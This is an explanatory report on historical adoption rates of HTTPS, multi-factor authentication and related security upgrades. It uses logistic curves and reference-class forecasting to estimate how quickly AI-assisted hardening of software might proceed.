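# How fast security technologies have spread, and what that implies for hardening the world with AI

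## What is hardening, and how can past rollouts be used to forecast it?

In computer security, hardening means changing a system so that fewer attacks on it can succeed. A household can harden its wireless router by replacing the factory password, switching off remote administration and installing the maker's latest update. An alert when a stranger logs in is detection, and a backup of the family's files is a means of recovery. Both are useful, but they aren't hardening because they don't make the router harder to break into.

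The US National Institute of Standards and Technology limits the term "hardening" to eliminating a means of attack by patching flaws and turning off unneeded services. *Hardening* (2025), a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation, also includes measures that only reduce a risk, as well as setting up intrusion detection systems. The broader definition, without intrusion detection, is more useful for forecasting because it covers measures such as a second login step, which lowers an attacker's chance of success without eliminating the means of attack.

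AI systems that find software flaws have made the speed of hardening a pressing question. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a small group of large US technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding them, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The developers of the Firefox browser wrote in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." The cryptographer Bruce Schneier agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), on Schneier on Security, provided that defenders can write patches and get them to users quickly. If AI can find and repair weaknesses, how soon could most of the world's systems be safer?

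Discovery of vulnerabilities has clearly sped up. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites a count in The Register showing that publicly disclosed vulnerabilities for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. The evidence on repair is less clear. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that firms with early access more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. But Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 fixed vulnerabilities after seven months, out of thousands that Glasswing had reported, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Both findings can be true, since Mosk's data include only disclosed flaws and software makers often keep a flaw secret until they have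 a fix.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that when governments and AI companies restrict dangerous models, the restrictions become less effective over time. The cost of training a model to a given level keeps falling, so more developers can reach it, and anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) can cheaply remove its safeguards. The paper therefore calls for society to reduce the harm that a capability does once people have it. Hardening is a form of what the paper calls defence, in which someone uses an AI system to attack but the attack fails. People disagree about whether hardening can happen in time, and the dispute is partly about how fast similar changes have happened in the past.

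### Five earlier upgrades

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website and lets the browser check that it has reached the genuine site. This prevents someone on the same café network from reading or altering the pages. Each website's operator has to obtain a certificate, a file that browsers use to verify the site's identity, and turn on the encryption. Netscape, the maker of an early browser, introduced HTTPS in 1994.

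Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone or a touch on a small hardware key, so a stolen password alone no longer opens the account. The service has to offer the option, and the account holder or an employer usually has to turn it on. Some companies were giving their staff code-generating tokens in the 1980s, and Google made the option available to all its account holders in 2011.

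DNSSEC protects the domain name system, the directory that turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a machine. It adds digital signatures to the directory's answers, so a computer can reject a forged answer that would send the visitor to an attacker's machine. It works only if domain holders sign their records and the operators of lookup servers check the signatures. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published the first version in 1997 and the core of the current version in 2005.

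IPv6 is an addressing standard, not a security measure. It succeeds IPv4, whose roughly 4.3 billion addresses are too few for the world's devices, and it requires changes from network operators, device makers and websites. The same task force first published it in December 1995. We include it because it is the best-measured upgrade of the whole internet. Google has charted the share of its users who connect over IPv6 since 2008. Its spread is good evidence of how coordination and old equipment affect a rollout, but not of how strongly fear of attack motivates people.

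Memory-safe languages prevent most of the programming mistakes that, in C and C++, can let an attacker read or overwrite parts of a computer's memory. *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP) for AI-driven code hardening, treats code in languages like C and C++ as a major source of vulnerabilities in digital infrastructure. A memory-safe language protects only the code that developers write or rewrite in it. Java brought this protection to mainstream programming in 1995, and Rust, which reached version 1.0 in 2015, brought it to low-level software, which developers had mostly written in C and C++.

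### The outside view

In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wants every enterprise that uses software to harden its defences "ideally in the next few months". On the Effective Altruism Forum, *patching all security relevant open source software* allows potentially less than a year for an even larger job, because openly available models are catching up and frontier models are becoming more dangerous. Both deadlines are based on the pace of AI. How long the work will take is a separate question, and people tend to answer it badly when they reason only from their own plan.

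Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, called this error the planning fallacy. They argued that people rely mainly on what they know about the case at hand, even when they know little, rather than on how similar cases turned out. Part of the problem is that the chance of at least one setback can be large even when each is unlikely. A building, for example, opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If a plan has ten independent steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of running to schedule, the whole plan has about a 35 per cent chance. Kahneman and Tversky thought that adding a margin for delay rarely helps enough, because planners adjust from the original date and stay too close to it. They advised asking how long such projects usually take, an approach that later writers call the outside view.

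Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested the idea on 37 Canadian students who were close to finishing an honours thesis. The students' best guesses of how long they would take averaged 33.9 days. Those who finished took 55.5 days on average, and four had not submitted when the records stopped two semesters later. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted. The students also predicted a finish date assuming everything went as poorly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by then.

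Further experiments suggested a cause of the optimistic bias. Students who thought aloud while predicting talked mostly about how the work would go, and they attributed past delays to temporary outside circumstances. When the researchers made students connect relevant past experience with the new prediction, the bias disappeared. Someone planning a hardening programme could explain away past delays in the same way, since every slow rollout had its own particular problems. But the outside view can also be too pessimistic. Observers who predicted when someone else would finish chose dates that were too late.

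Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members guessed that they needed 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert in curriculum development, then recalled that about 40 per cent of comparable teams had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The team carried on regardless and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

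Flyvbjerg turned the lesson into a procedure, reference-class forecasting, with three steps:

1. Choose a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Establish how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

He applied it to construction costs for the UK Department for Transport. The class for roads contained 172 finished projects. Based on their overruns, a new road budget needs an extra 15 per cent to have a 50 per cent chance of being enough, or an extra 32 per cent for an 80 per cent chance. For IT systems, the category closest to hardening, he had only a range of 10 to 200 per cent from an older review, with no underlying distribution.

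Flyvbjerg attributes bad forecasts to honest optimism and to strategic misrepresentation, in which people deliberately skew a forecast to get a project approved. Both may affect forecasts of hardening, since firms that sell AI security tools and groups seeking money for hardening programmes have an interest in promising fast rollouts.

AI may make past rollouts a poor guide. Flyvbjerg concedes that a good reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that history may fail to predict an outcome without precedent. But he says planners may expect to beat the class only if they have evidence that they will do the job significantly better than the people in it did. For hardening, that means showing which step of a rollout AI shortens, and by how much. Finding flaws faster will greatly shorten a rollout only if finding them was the slow part.

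Five technologies are too few to form a distribution in Flyvbjerg's sense, and they are not a random sample. All five are upgrades that lasted long enough for people to keep measuring their adoption. A fuller reference class would include abandoned efforts, as the curriculum expert's did, and would probably show a worse record.

### How to measure a rollout

Comparing the rollouts of technologies as different as a browser feature and a programming language requires a common scale. We can use the percentage of users, sites, devices or traffic that uses each technology. Plotting this percentage over time gives the adoption curve. Kahneman and Tversky faced the same problem with development projects, which are easier to compare by percentage overrun than by cost.

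Four dates describe most of such a curve: when the standard was published, when adoption began to climb steadily, and when it passed 50 and 90 per cent. It is useful to measure the wait before the climb separately from the climb, because a long wait and a slow climb need different remedies. A technology can take twenty years to spread because people had no reason to start using it until year fifteen, or because obstacles slowed its adoption from the beginning.

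Every percentage also needs its denominator, the thing it is a share of. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), a vendor analysis based mainly on data from the network company Cloudflare, shows how much the choice of denominator can change a figure.

| Denominator | HTTPS share, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Page loads in the Chrome browser (Google) | around 99% |
| Requests from people (Cloudflare, third quarter) | 98.86% |
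| All requests, people and bots (Cloudflare, third quarter) | 95.10% |
| Requests from bots (Cloudflare, third quarter) | 88.26% |
| Websites that use HTTPS by default (W3Techs) | about 90% |

The last row counts a rarely visited website as much as a popular one, while the first row gives it almost no weight. Small changes also need careful interpretation. The human share rose above 99 per cent in September 2026, the same month that Cloudflare's sorting of people from bots shifted, and such a shift can raise the figure even if no site changes anything.

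Some technologies need two adoption curves because two parties must act, and either curve alone would mislead. One example is post-quantum key agreement, a newer protection against future quantum computers. In mid-2026, the browser supported it in 69.94 per cent of human requests, but only 9.37 per cent of the servers behind websites did.

Adopting a security technology also doesn't guarantee protection. TechnologyChecker crawled 26.1 million active domains in March 2026 and found that 283,317 had a broken certificate. Only 4.19 per cent used the strictest setting, which tells browsers in advance to refuse unencrypted connections to the site and all its subdomains.

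The tail consists of the systems that adopt a technology last or never. For HTTPS, these are largely automated programs. Browsers warn people about unencrypted pages, but nobody sees a warning when an old script makes an unencrypted request, and the script's author may not have looked at it in years. The tail matters more for security than its size suggests. Attackers can pick their targets, so 90% adoption may not reduce successful attacks by 90%.

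### The logistic curve

Adoption curves often resemble a stretched letter S, slow at first, steep in the middle and slow again near the top. The usual formula for this shape is the logistic curve:

s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(-k(t - t0)))

Here s(t) is the share of adopters at time t, t0 is the date at which the share reaches 50 per cent, and k sets the steepness. The formula follows from assuming that the share grows at the rate k × s × (1 - s). Growth is slow when there are few adopters to copy or few people left to convert.

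The 10-90 time, which is how long the share takes to go from 10 to 90 per cent, depends on k alone. To derive it, divide the share of adopters by the share of non-adopters and take the natural logarithm:

ln(s/(1 - s)) = k(t - t0)

At 10 per cent the ratio inside the logarithm is 1/9, and at 90 per cent it is 9. Subtracting the equation for the earlier date from the equation for the later one gives

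k × (10-90 time) = ln(9) - ln(1/9) = ln(81)

so the 10-90 time is ln(81)/k, or about 4.39/k. With time in years, a five-year climb has a k of about 0.88 and a twenty-year climb a k of about 0.22. At the midpoint the faster technology gains some 22 percentage points a year and the slower one between five and six.

By the same equation, going from 90 to 99 per cent takes ln(11)/k, or about 2.40/k, which is a little more than half the time it takes to go from 10 to 90 per cent. A technology that took five years to go from 10 to 90 per cent would need another 2.7 years to reach 99, and one that took twenty years would need almost eleven more.

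All of this assumes that k stays constant, but a single decision by the maker of a leading browser can change it suddenly. A growth rate fitted to past data therefore applies to a new effort only if similar forces are at work. The formula also leaves out the delay before adoption starts to climb, and it assumes that everyone eventually adopts. If 40 per cent of systems never will, because their owners have gone or the hardware cannot take the update, adoption levels off at 60 per cent and never reaches 90. This is hard to detect early, because a curve that will stop at 60 per cent can look almost identical in its first years to one that will reach 100.

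## How did HTTPS come to cover almost every page load?

Only a minority of the web used HTTPS for about twenty years, but it then spread to most of the web in about five. In the 1990s and 2000s, sites mostly used it for login and payment pages. Some large services later extended it to everything, including Gmail in 2010 and Twitter in 2012. Even so, Firefox users loaded fewer than 30 per cent of pages over HTTPS in 2014, according to *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, Mozilla, 2025).

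Google's figures for Chrome start in early 2015. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) puts the HTTPS share of page loads at around 30 to 45 per cent that year and 95 to 99 per cent around 2020, with little progress since. On desktop computers, the share had passed half by November 2016 (Chromium Blog, 2016). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, gave an average of 66 per cent for the end of 2017 and dated the halfway point for internet traffic to February 2017 (EFF, 2017).

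The top of this curve is less certain than the middle. Google wrote in August 2023, in a post quoted by OSnews' *Chrome*, that a "stubborn 5-10%" of traffic was still on unencrypted HTTP. In October 2025 the HTTPS share was 95 per cent on Windows but only 84 per cent on Linux. A safer estimate is that HTTPS passed 90 per cent in Chrome on most platforms around 2020 and gained a few points over the next five years.

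### What the counts measured

The most detailed picture of HTTPS's rise dates from February 2017, when the rise was about half complete. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, by Felt, Barnes and colleagues, combined usage reports from Chrome and Firefox, scans of websites and samples of traffic from a Japanese backbone network. The researchers wanted a single number for HTTPS adoption but concluded that there isn't one.

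Even when measured only by page loads, the HTTPS share can vary with how people browse. Suppose someone searches for cats and opens nine unencrypted results, each in a new tab. Only the search page uses HTTPS, so the share is one in ten. Someone else opens the same nine results in a single window and presses the back button after each one. The search page reloads each time, so the share is about half, although both people saw the same pages.

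The HTTPS share also depends on what counts as a page load. On Facebook, for example, clicking a friend's name changes the address and the content without loading a new page. Counting these clicks raised the HTTPS share by about 20 percentage points in desktop Chrome, because the sites built this way were mostly large ones that already used HTTPS. For Americans using Chrome on Windows, HTTPS covered 63 per cent of page loads without these clicks, 77 per cent with them, and 76 per cent of viewing time.

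Counts by request can also mislead because some pages make many more requests than others. A page may request its text, images and scripts separately, and the Washington Post's front page made 262 requests. If a person visits one HTTP page that makes a single request and one HTTPS page that makes nine, 90 per cent of the requests use HTTPS but only half of the pages do.

The website scans produced much lower figures than the browsers did. Some of the scans used rankings from Alexa, an Amazon service that estimated site traffic.

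| Websites or servers, February 2017 | HTTPS available | HTTPS by default |
|---|---|---|
| 100 popular sites not owned by Google | 54% | 44% |
| Alexa's global top 100 | 87% | 23% |
| Alexa's top million | 40% | 10% |
| All servers found at IPv4 addresses | 10% | not measured |

Twenty of Alexa's top 100 were Google sites, which supported HTTPS but did not count as using it by default because of how they redirected visitors. That explains much of the gap in the second row. The main pattern is that popular sites supported HTTPS more often than obscure ones. A few heavily used sites could therefore raise the share of page loads using HTTPS while most site operators had not adopted it.

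Felt and colleagues also forecast that, at the rates they saw, top sites would be almost entirely HTTPS within a year and a half and desktop browsing largely so within two years. They expected widespread adoption among less popular sites to take five more years, unless a new tool, hosting service or outreach effort brought a breakthrough. The desktop forecast fits the Chrome series reasonably well. The forecast for less popular sites is harder to check because later counts use different lists of sites. All three forecasts were made in the middle of the climb, when the growth rate is easiest to see.

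Measures of HTTPS use still differed years later. *Browser-side HTTPS support now almost complete*, published by SIDN, which runs the Dutch .nl domain, reports HTTPS on 98 per cent of requests to Cloudflare, 86 per cent of websites in a W3Techs scan and 80 per cent of Firefox page loads. Only 48 per cent of .nl websites had a valid certificate. About 30 per cent of .nl names are parked (registered but without a real site), and many other sites have few visitors or none.

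The Firefox figure was low mainly because of an old counting method. When Kerschbaumer and colleagues added new measurements to Firefox for about 140 million users in early 2025, 90.4 per cent of page loads began as HTTPS and the browser upgraded another 1.7 per cent. The total of about 92 per cent is much closer to Chrome's.

### Why sites switched

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA) while working as a contractor for it. The documents showed that the NSA and its partners collected internet traffic in bulk. Anyone who taps a cable can read unencrypted pages, so the documents gave companies a reason to encrypt even pages that held no passwords or card numbers.

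Tampering was a second reason. Felt and colleagues say the industry's joint efforts began when surveillance and tampering became widely known, and the tampering cases they cite are all from 2014 and 2015. Verizon, a US mobile operator, inserted tracking codes into its customers' web traffic, a company injected advertisements for cable providers, and a Chinese system known as the Great Cannon altered traffic passing through it. These cases weakened the argument that a page with nothing sensitive on it needs no protection, because an attacker can insert malicious code into any unencrypted page, even a recipe.

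A small site's operator who wanted HTTPS still usually had to buy a certificate, prove control of the domain, copy files to the server, edit the configuration and remember to do it all again before the certificate expired. Mayer, Krombholz and colleagues found in *Securing the Internet, One HTTP 200 OK at a Time* that even experienced administrators could struggle to set up HTTPS securely.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority (an organisation that issues certificates), opened to the public in December 2015. It charged nothing and replaced the manual work with a protocol called ACME, for Automatic Certificate Management Environment. In the usual case it works like this:

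1. The operator installs a small program, the ACME client, on the web server. The client creates a cryptographic key and opens an account with Let's Encrypt.
2. The client requests a certificate for a domain, say example.org.
3. Let's Encrypt replies with a random value. The client must combine it with a fingerprint of its account key and publish the result at a set address on example.org. It can instead publish a related value in the domain's DNS records.
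4. Let's Encrypt looks for the answer there. Finding it shows that whoever made the request controls the domain.
5. The client creates a separate key for the website and sends the public half. Let's Encrypt signs a certificate for that key and returns it.
6. The client installs the certificate and repeats the process before it expires, with nobody having to remember.

The test establishes control of a domain and nothing else. A fraudster who registers a misleading name can pass it too.

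Felt and colleagues note that Let's Encrypt had more than 20 million active certificates by January 2017. Aas, Barnes and colleagues, who built it, report in *Let's Encrypt* (2019) that it had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names by January 2019. The certificate count is so high partly because each certificate lasted only 90 days, so the same site needed several a year. Let's Encrypt also had more valid certificates than all other browser-trusted authorities combined, though this can't be converted into a share of page loads.

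Automation has since made certificates easier to change. In December 2026 Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* set a deadline of 15 March 2027, after which Chrome will show a full-page warning for any site whose certificate depends on an authority with a particular older type of key. About a quarter of the certificates Chrome trusts are affected, according to El Destape's *El cambio de seguridad de Chrome que podría mostrar alertas*, but more than 99 per cent of those will expire before the deadline. Most operators only need to make sure that their next renewal comes from a different authority key. A deadline about three months away would have been much more disruptive when certificates lasted for years and had to be replaced manually.

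Free certificates still required someone to install a client. Companies that run many sites removed that step by turning on HTTPS for their customers, who didn't have to do anything. Cloudflare, whose network sits between visitors and its customers' servers, switched on free encryption for all its customers in September 2014. WordPress.com did the same in April 2016 for the blogs it hosts under their owners' domain names. Cloudflare's version could leave traffic between its network and the customer's server unencrypted, though, so a browser could show a connection as secure when only part of the route was encrypted.

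Google also gave sites an incentive to adopt HTTPS by announcing in August 2014 that its search engine would favor HTTPS sites in its rankings, though only as "a very lightweight signal". Kerschbaumer and colleagues say that this "presumably" helped, and a stronger claim would be hard to support.

Browser makers put more pressure on sites by reserving new features for HTTPS pages. These included push notifications and service workers, which let a site work offline. In April 2016 Chrome also stopped giving a visitor's location to HTTP pages, so a shop whose website used it to find the nearest branch had to switch to HTTPS or lose that function. The pressure worked best on companies that wanted advanced features and had developers to maintain their sites, since an abandoned blog had no use for features like push notifications.

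Some companies worried that switching to HTTPS would slow their pages, lower their search ranking or cut their advertising income. According to Justia, the technology news site CNET said at Google's 2017 developer conference that all three had improved after it switched. This was one company's account, given at an event held by HTTPS's leading promoter, but it would have reassured other publishers.

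Browser warnings came last. In September 2016, *Moving towards a more secure web* (Schechter 2016) announced that Chrome would label HTTP pages "Not secure" from January 2017 if they collected passwords or card details. Google extended the label to other input forms in October 2017, and to every HTTP page with version 68 in July 2018. The label made no technical difference to the connection, but it showed visitors a weakness that the site's operator had previously been able to ignore.

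### Telling the causes apart

The labels cannot have started the growth of HTTPS, because more than half of desktop page loads already used it before the first labels appeared. Böck explains that Google held back from labelling every HTTP page because constant warnings would have taught people to ignore them, and that the growth of HTTPS made it possible to label every page in 2018. Because this growth helped bring about the labels, a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate their effect.

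Let's Encrypt is a more plausible cause of the fastest growth. Firefox's HTTPS share doubled between 2016 and 2019, soon after Let's Encrypt opened. But most of the other measures were introduced in the same few years, and HTTPS was already growing before Let's Encrypt. On the Japanese backbone, it rose from around 20 per cent of web traffic in January 2014 to around 40 per cent in January 2017. Kerschbaumer and colleagues list the possible causes but decline to choose among them.

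Felt and colleagues attribute the growth of HTTPS among top sites to public demand and to sites wanting to use features such as service workers. They attribute its growth among smaller sites to Let's Encrypt and to publishing platforms such as Squarespace. This is plausible, since large companies could always afford certificates but hobbyists could not always manage one. However, the explanation is the judgement of people who worked on HTTPS at Google, Mozilla and Cisco, and their data contain no comparison group.

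In 2015 the White House ordered federal agencies to move their public websites to HTTPS. 18F (2017), a report by a government digital-services office, found that the share of the executive branch's .gov domains supporting HTTPS rose from a clear minority to a clear majority, overtaking the private sector. Federal agencies and private organizations could use the same free certificates and had to work with the same browsers, so the order probably explains much of the difference. But agencies also had help from government technologists, and 18F was assessing its own government's policy.

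A later change in Firefox gives a cleaner test of one cause, the default setting. Since 2020 Firefox users had been able to turn on a strict mode that asked for consent before any HTTP connection. Fewer than 1 per cent did so, Mozilla reports, and about a third of those who tried it switched it off again. In March 2025 Mozilla gave everyone a milder version, which tries HTTPS first and falls back to HTTP without a warning if that fails. HTTPS requests rose by at least 1.5 per cent, although Mozilla cautions that web traffic also varies with the season. The gain was small because little HTTP traffic was left to convert, but the new default reached people who would never have opened the settings page.

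The evidence supports a combination of causes. Free certificates and hosting companies made it easier to switch to HTTPS, while browsers and some governments pressured sites to leave HTTP. The evidence isn't enough to assign each cause a percentage of the growth.

### The remaining HTTP pages

Many of the page loads that still lack HTTPS are on private networks. Many home routers, for example, use the same address, 192.168.0.1, for their settings page. Nobody owns that address, so a certificate authority has no owner to verify and cannot issue a certificate for it. Company intranets that use short internal names have the same problem.

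These private pages account for most of the difference between platforms in Chrome. Without them, the HTTPS share rises from 84 to nearly 97 per cent on Linux and from 95 to 98 per cent on Windows, and it exceeds 99 per cent on Android and Mac. The share in Firefox also rises without local pages, to about 97.5 per cent, since they made up 5.5 per cent of its page loads in early 2025 and other HTTP pages only 2.4 per cent. An attacker has to be on the same local network to exploit a private page, so the risk is lower, though not zero.

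Old equipment is a smaller but more permanent problem. According to Google's *HTTPS encryption on the web*, some devices cannot handle modern encryption and no longer receive updates, so they may never support it. Some servers are also neglected, and some site operators see no need to change. SIDN suspects that medium-sized sites do worst, though it has no statistics to confirm this. It thinks the biggest sites do well because the internet is central to their activities, and small ones because they are usually hosted by large companies that use security as a selling point. Medium-sized sites tend to have independent hosts or developers and may get less attention.

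HTTPS coverage also varies by country. In the Firefox data for early 2025, HTTPS covered 98.0 per cent of page loads in Denmark, 62.4 per cent in Uganda, 55.2 per cent in Myanmar and 51.2 per cent in Sudan. The average for ten of the least developed countries was 72.2 per cent. Kerschbaumer and colleagues suspect that the worldwide curve flattened partly because of new internet users in such countries. Poverty cannot fully explain the low figures, since Burkina Faso reached 94.9 per cent. Google says that some countries also block or degrade HTTPS traffic.

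A country that lags can also catch up. In 2017 people in Japan, South Korea and China used HTTPS far less than people in most other countries. The typical Firefox user in Japan loaded 37 per cent of pages over HTTPS, against 67 per cent in the United States, and Felt and colleagues could not explain the difference. By 2025 Japan had reached 93.8 per cent. Japan's 2017 and 2025 figures come from different methods, but that would not account for such a large rise.

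### Chrome's change of default in 2026

The few per cent of page loads that still use HTTP are enough for an attacker, who needs only one unencrypted connection to send a victim to a malicious page. Visitors cannot see some of these connections, because an HTTP address may forward them to an HTTPS one before the "Not secure" label has time to appear. Thompson and colleagues argued in October 2025 that the plateau would last indefinitely if browsers did nothing, and announced that from October 2026 Chrome 154 would ask permission before opening a public HTTP site.

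Google made Chrome warn users by default before insecure HTTP connections, roughly on schedule. The more than one billion people using Chrome's Enhanced Safe Browsing were due to get the change first, in April 2026. The stable release of Chrome 154 came on 22 September, according to *谷歌 Chrome 154 浏览器发布*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) confirmed on 21 October that the prompt was on by default for all users.

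Under the new default, Chrome tries HTTPS first. If the site doesn't support it, Chrome shows a prompt that lets the user continue over HTTP or go back. The prompt doesn't appear for private addresses, and it doesn't reappear for a site the user has approved unless they go at least two weeks without visiting it.

Google first tried the setting on a small percentage of Chrome 141 users. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and the user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three. Early data from the full rollout show even fewer warnings. Nearly 95 per cent of desktop users see none in a given week and fewer than 1 per cent see three or more, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026), which quotes Google's engineers. The exemptions reduce the number of warnings, so these figures measure how often the change interrupts people,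 not how much HTTP is left.

Some site owners object to the pressure to adopt HTTPS. The blogger Dave Winer, whose archive goes back to the 1990s, wrote in Scripting News' *Let me say this* (2026) that a page on HTTPS can include only material that is also on HTTPS, which makes converting decades of old posts a huge job. Browsers now help somewhat by requesting old images over HTTPS automatically, but an image fails to load if its server doesn't support HTTPS, and browsers still block insecure scripts. In December, after Chrome put its warning in front of a page from 2000, Winer conceded in Scripting News (2026) that the wording was "strictly true" but argued that one company had no right to judge the rest of the web.

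Kerschbaumer and colleagues at Mozilla share part of that concern. They oppose blocking HTTP outright because it would cut off access to old sites that nobody will ever convert to HTTPS. They suggest that browsers could one day keep loading HTTP sites created before a fixed date and refuse newer ones, but they don't yet know how a browser would reliably determine a site's age.

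## What made people and companies adopt multi-factor authentication?

A website's operator can turn on HTTPS without its visitors doing anything, but multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires each account holder to register a phone, an app or a key and then use it to log in. Few people did so while it was optional, and adoption rose fastest where a service or an employer decided for them. How much safer MFA made them depends on which second step they used.

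### What a fake login page can defeat

Suppose an attacker emails an employee a link to a copy of the company's login page. If the company sends login codes by text message, the attack can go like this:

1. The employee types a username and password into the copy.
2. The attacker's software enters them on the real page.
3. The real page accepts the password and sends a code to the employee's phone.
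4. The employee types the code into the copy, and the software enters it on the real page before it expires.

The attacker is now logged in as the employee, even though the account has MFA. Codes from an authenticator app fail the same way, because a person can type them into the wrong page too. X's *Account Security* explains that an attacker can also hijack a phone number and receive text-message codes directly.

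Some services instead send a prompt to the user's phone asking whether to allow the login. When the attacker tries to log in on the real page, the service sends a genuine prompt, and an employee who believes they are logging in will probably approve it. Forrester's *Microsoft Makes Passkeys Default* (2026) also lists "MFA fatigue" attacks, in which the attacker triggers one prompt after another until the user approves one.

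Passkeys close this gap. A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys. The website holds the public key, and the private key stays on the user's phone, computer or hardware key, or in a synced store such as iCloud Keychain. At each login, the site sends a fresh random value, the user's device signs it with the private key, and the site checks the signature. The device also links each pair of keys to the real site's domain, as @IT's *Microsoft Entra ID、パスキーをデフォルトの認証に SMS・音声認証は廃止* (2026) explains. A fake page has a different domain, so the device won't sign in to it even if the page fools the user. Modern hardware security keys work on the same principle, and security specialists call both methods phishing-resistant.

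Even a weak second step stops an attacker who has only a password, and stolen passwords are plentiful. In 2016 Google collected 3.3 billion stolen credentials, including 67 million valid Google passwords. According to Microsoft's research, MFA can block more than 99.2 per cent of attempts to take over an account. The figure is probably that high because so many attacks just try stolen or guessed passwords in bulk, so it is a poor guide to how well MFA stops an attacker who has built a fake login page.

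### When it was optional

In January 2018, seven years after Google introduced its second login step, fewer than 10 per cent of active Google accounts used it, according to Dark Reading's *Less than 10% of Gmail Users Employ Two-Factor Authentication* (2018). Grzegorz Milka, the Google engineer who gave the figure, said the company had not made the second step the default because it feared the inconvenience would drive users away. Google instead asked for extra proof of identity only when a login looked suspicious.

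Some people didn't use two-factor authentication because they didn't know it existed. CyberScoop's *Less than 10 percent of Google users turn on two-factor authentication* cites 2017 research by Yubico, a maker of hardware keys, which found that most Americans had never heard of it. But people with a lot to lose also went without it. John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, didn't use it on the Google account from which hackers took his emails.

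Twitter's figures were lower still. In the second half of 2020, 2.3 per cent of active accounts had two-factor authentication turned on, WeLiveSecurity (2021) reported. Of those, 79.6 per cent used text messages and 0.5 per cent used a security key, according to a forum post by silversurfer, *Twitter reveals surprisingly low two-factor auth (2FA) adoption rate*. So about one active account in 9,000 used a security key, which a fake login page can't defeat.

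A year later, Twitter's share had risen to 2.6 per cent. Fitting a logistic curve to the two figures gives a 10-90 time of about 35 years, although rounding alone means it could be anywhere from 26 to 52. The figures are old, and many Twitter accounts hold little worth protecting, but the figures still show how slowly an optional protection can spread on a large service that recommends it.

### When the provider decided

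In 2021 Google began turning on two-step verification for its users automatically. It started with accounts that were already "appropriately configured", according to HotHardware's *Google Claims Forcing 2FA On 150M User Accounts Led To 50 Percent* (2022). In October it set a target of 150 million accounts by the end of the year. It also gave YouTube creators until 1 November to turn on two-step verification or lose access to their channels, Fortune (2021) reported.

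Google met its target. *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reported that by February 2022 Google had automatically enrolled more than 150 million people and required more than 2 million creators to use a second step. That was a large number of people to enroll in under a year, but a small share of the billions who use Google's products. Google told Fortune that it expected to require a second step from everyone eventually.

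Kim, a security director at Google, also reported that account compromises fell by 50 per cent among these users. This is one of the few measurements of how an MFA rollout affected account theft, but it is hard to interpret. According to 9to5Google (2022), Google was comparing these users with people it had not enrolled. Those people's accounts had not been ready for enrolment, so their owners may already have been less careful, which would exaggerate the benefit. But Google already challenged suspicious logins on every account, so the 50 per cent is a gain on top of that protection, and a service that relies only on passwords might gain more. The second step Google added was a prompt on the user's phone, as Dark Reading's *Google Cuts User Account Compromises in Half With Simple Change* describes, and a fake page can defeat that kind of prompt.

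GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, took a stricter approach. An attacker who takes over a developer's account may be able to insert malicious code into software that thousands of companies use. In May 2022 GitHub announced that everyone who contributes code would need a second step by the end of 2023. It began on 13 March 2023 with small groups, which it chose by what their members had done on the site or the code they had contributed. GitHub's *Raising the bar for software security* (2023) sets out the schedule for each group:

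- GitHub emailed users about 45 days before their deadline and showed them weekly reminders.
- After the deadline, users saw a prompt each day, which they could postpone for up to a week.
- GitHub then blocked access to the site until they had set up a second step.
- Twenty-eight days after setting it up, users had to show that it still worked.

GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95 per cent of the contributors who were required to use two-factor authentication in 2023 complied. Adoption among all active contributors, including people who only commented, rose by 54 per cent relative to an unstated starting level, so we can't calculate what share of them used it. GitHub had not extended the requirement to everyone by its original deadline. In April 2024 it was still deciding how to extend it beyond the groups it had put first, and looking for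 ways to help developers who had no phone or no control over the software on their computers.

GitHub's results are also relevant to Milka's fear of inconvenience. Requests for help with two-factor authentication fell by a third while adoption was rising. GitHub credits its preparation, including redesigned setup pages and automated handling of locked-out users. The check after 28 days led a quarter of users to repair a second step they had lost or set up wrongly. A consumer service might have a harder time, since an annoyed email user can change provider more easily than a developer can leave the site where colleagues keep their code.

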